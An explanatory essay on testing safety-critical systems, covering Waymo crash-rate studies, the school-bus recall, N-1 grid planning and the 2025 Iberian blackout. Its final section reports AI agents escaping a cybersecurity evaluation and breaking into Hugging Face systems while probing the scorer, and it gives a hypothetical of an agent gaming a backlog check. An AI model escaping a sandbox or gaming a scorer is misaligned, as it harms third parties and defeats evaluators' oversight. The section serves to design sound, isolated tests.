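Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's driverless trips up to January 2025 with human driving in the same places and on the same types of road, in the same types of vehicle. At junctions, vehicle-to-vehicle crashes with a reported injury were 96% less frequent for Waymo (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those that set off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Waymo's rate of crashes with suspected serious injuries was also significantly lower.

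The researchers work for Waymo, which supplied the mileage, but the crash reports came from a federal database that outsiders can check. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), an insurance study in which Waymo staff also took part, covers liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26.

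Two injury claims instead of 26 is a reduction of 92%. If the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the true reduction is about 72% to 99%. This is strong evidence of a large improvement, though its exact size is uncertain.

Deaths are much harder to judge because they are so rare. Human driving in the United States results in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would be expected to have fewer than one in 56.7 million miles. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Showing a 20% improvement would take about 11 billion miles, or more than a century for a fleet driving two million miles a week. DARPA used the 11-billion-mile figure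 in its briefing to argue that traditional testing is impractical.

Rarer events are even harder to measure. The miles driven so far cannot establish how often a software update might make many cars fail at once, or how a fleet would behave in a major earthquake. Such failures are also not independent from car to car, so evidence does not grow in proportion to the number of cars.

The records also combine different software versions, and the driving conditions they cover change as the service expands. Waymo, for instance, opened motorway trips to the public in November 2025, but millions of miles on city streets are weak evidence of how well its cars merge at high speed. A testbed can help by measuring each new version under each new set of conditions, instead of averaging over the company's whole history.

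### The school-bus recall

People outside Waymo revealed the problem. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after media coverage of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Cameras on the Austin school district's buses recorded repeated violations. Waymo finished installing corrected software in November and filed the recall in December.

The first fix did not work well enough. Austin's count rose from 19 violations in early December to 23 by late January, and most of the violations in NHTSA's later inquiry happened after Waymo had declared the fix complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, which suggests that later changes helped. At the earlier rate of roughly one violation per 1,250 encounters, with 2,000 encounters a week, ten school weeks would have produced about 16 violations. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records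 it and the authorities act, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

A mileage test could easily have missed this fault. If Waymo's cars drove two million miles and met 2,000 buses each week, they met one bus per 1,000 miles and committed one violation per 1.25 million miles. A test of a million ordinary miles would have had about a 45% chance of containing no violation. Staging 3,000 bus encounters would have had about a 91% chance of producing at least one, if they were as difficult as real ones.

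Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that neither scenario-based nor mileage-based testing is always better. Scenarios are efficient when testers know which situations to stage, while ordinary driving can reveal situations they didn't anticipate.

The details of the bus test would have mattered as much as the number of runs. The car would have passed a test that ended once it had stopped. The rule should instead require the car to stay at zero speed from its first stop until the bus has switched off its lights and pulled in its arm. Testers could then vary how long the bus waits, where the car stands, whether other traffic moves, and whether something briefly hides the lights or the arm. The test must be closed-loop, because a recording would not show what happens after the car pulls away.

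After a repair, the testers should rerun the known violations and also stage new encounters that the developers have not seen.

### Planning a grid for one or two losses

Power engineers have long used a fixed list of disturbances. Under the N−1 rule, a grid must keep working after it loses any single major piece of equipment, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Under the stricter N−1−1 rule, it must also keep working after a second loss, once operators have had time to adjust the grid.

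For example, three lines bring 180 megawatts (MW) into a city, and each can carry 100. Normally each carries 60. If one fails, the others carry 90 each, so the grid passes N−1. If a second failed immediately, the last line would have to carry 180 and would overload. But if operators start a local plant that supplies 80 MW before the second failure, the two remaining lines carry 50 each. When one of them fails, the last line carries 100, its limit, so the grid passes N−1−1.

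The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) standard TPL-001 requires planners to simulate both kinds of loss. They may plan to disconnect some customers after some pairs of losses to save the rest of the grid. They must also study more extreme events, such as the loss of a whole substation, but the standard doesn't require the grid to survive them.

The rules are a good model for a testbed in several ways. Everyone knows the disturbances in advance, the pass mark is clear, and a planner can check the loss of each piece of equipment. A grid with 1,000 pieces of equipment has 1,000 possible single losses and 499,500 possible pairs. It also has about 166 million possible groups of three, so planners have to choose which of those to study.

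### The blackout that started with high voltage

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power within seconds. That October, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published an expert panel's factual report, *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*. The panel described a cascade caused by excessive voltage, the first of its kind in Europe.

Two periods of oscillation disturbed the grid in the half-hour before the collapse. Operators changed the power flows and connected more lines, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. Some power plants then disconnected. Some of these had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that supports electric and magnetic fields. Losing them pushed the voltage higher, which made more plants disconnect.

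ENTSO-E initially estimated that plants in southern Spain together producing about 2,200 MW disconnected within 20 seconds. The continental European grid keeps enough fast reserve to replace 3,000 MW, so the initial loss was not exceptionally large. But that reserve corrects a shortage of power and does not lower the voltage, so a stress test that counted only lost megawatts would have underestimated the danger.

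The Spanish government's investigation also concluded that the grid had too little capacity to control voltage. Ten conventional plants had been scheduled to control voltage, but one became unavailable and the grid operator did not replace it. According to the government, some of the others absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and some plants disconnected when they should have stayed connected. The companies and the grid operator disagree about how to divide the blame.

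An N−1 list usually starts from a particular state of the grid and removes equipment from it. In Spain, the grid was already weak at the start, and the operators' corrections raised the voltage. Each disconnection made the next more likely, so such losses can't be treated as independent entries on a list.

A testbed for grid controllers should therefore keep the fixed list and add closed-loop tests that begin in weak states. The simulator should use the actual settings at which plants disconnect and include some plants that don't follow them. Testers should vary how many plants control the voltage and let the controller respond to oscillations, then check whether its response creates a new problem. Supply-chain controllers need the same check, because one that responds to a late delivery with many urgent orders could block the next warehouse.

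### Tests that must test themselves

A test can also fail because the system under test escapes the test environment. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI did this and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

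An agent that learns how the scorer works may raise its score without getting better at the task. In a supply-chain test, it could discover that the checker counts backlog only on Fridays and delay shortages until Saturday. The published cost would fall, but customers would wait just as long.

Testbed organisers need to test isolation and scoring before they test any agent. They can try to reach outside addresses and protected files from inside the environment, and stop all runs if any attempt succeeds. The scoring program should run on a separate machine that the agent cannot read or change, and should recompute costs from the agent's actions instead of accepting reported totals.

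Organisers should also test the scorer on cases with known answers, such as a feasible plan with a known cost, a plan that overloads the van by one unit, and a plan that creates stock from nothing. If the scorer accepts either of the last two, every published violation rate that relied on it is in doubt. Organisers should repeat these checks after each software change and keep complete logs so that someone outside the team can recalculate the results.
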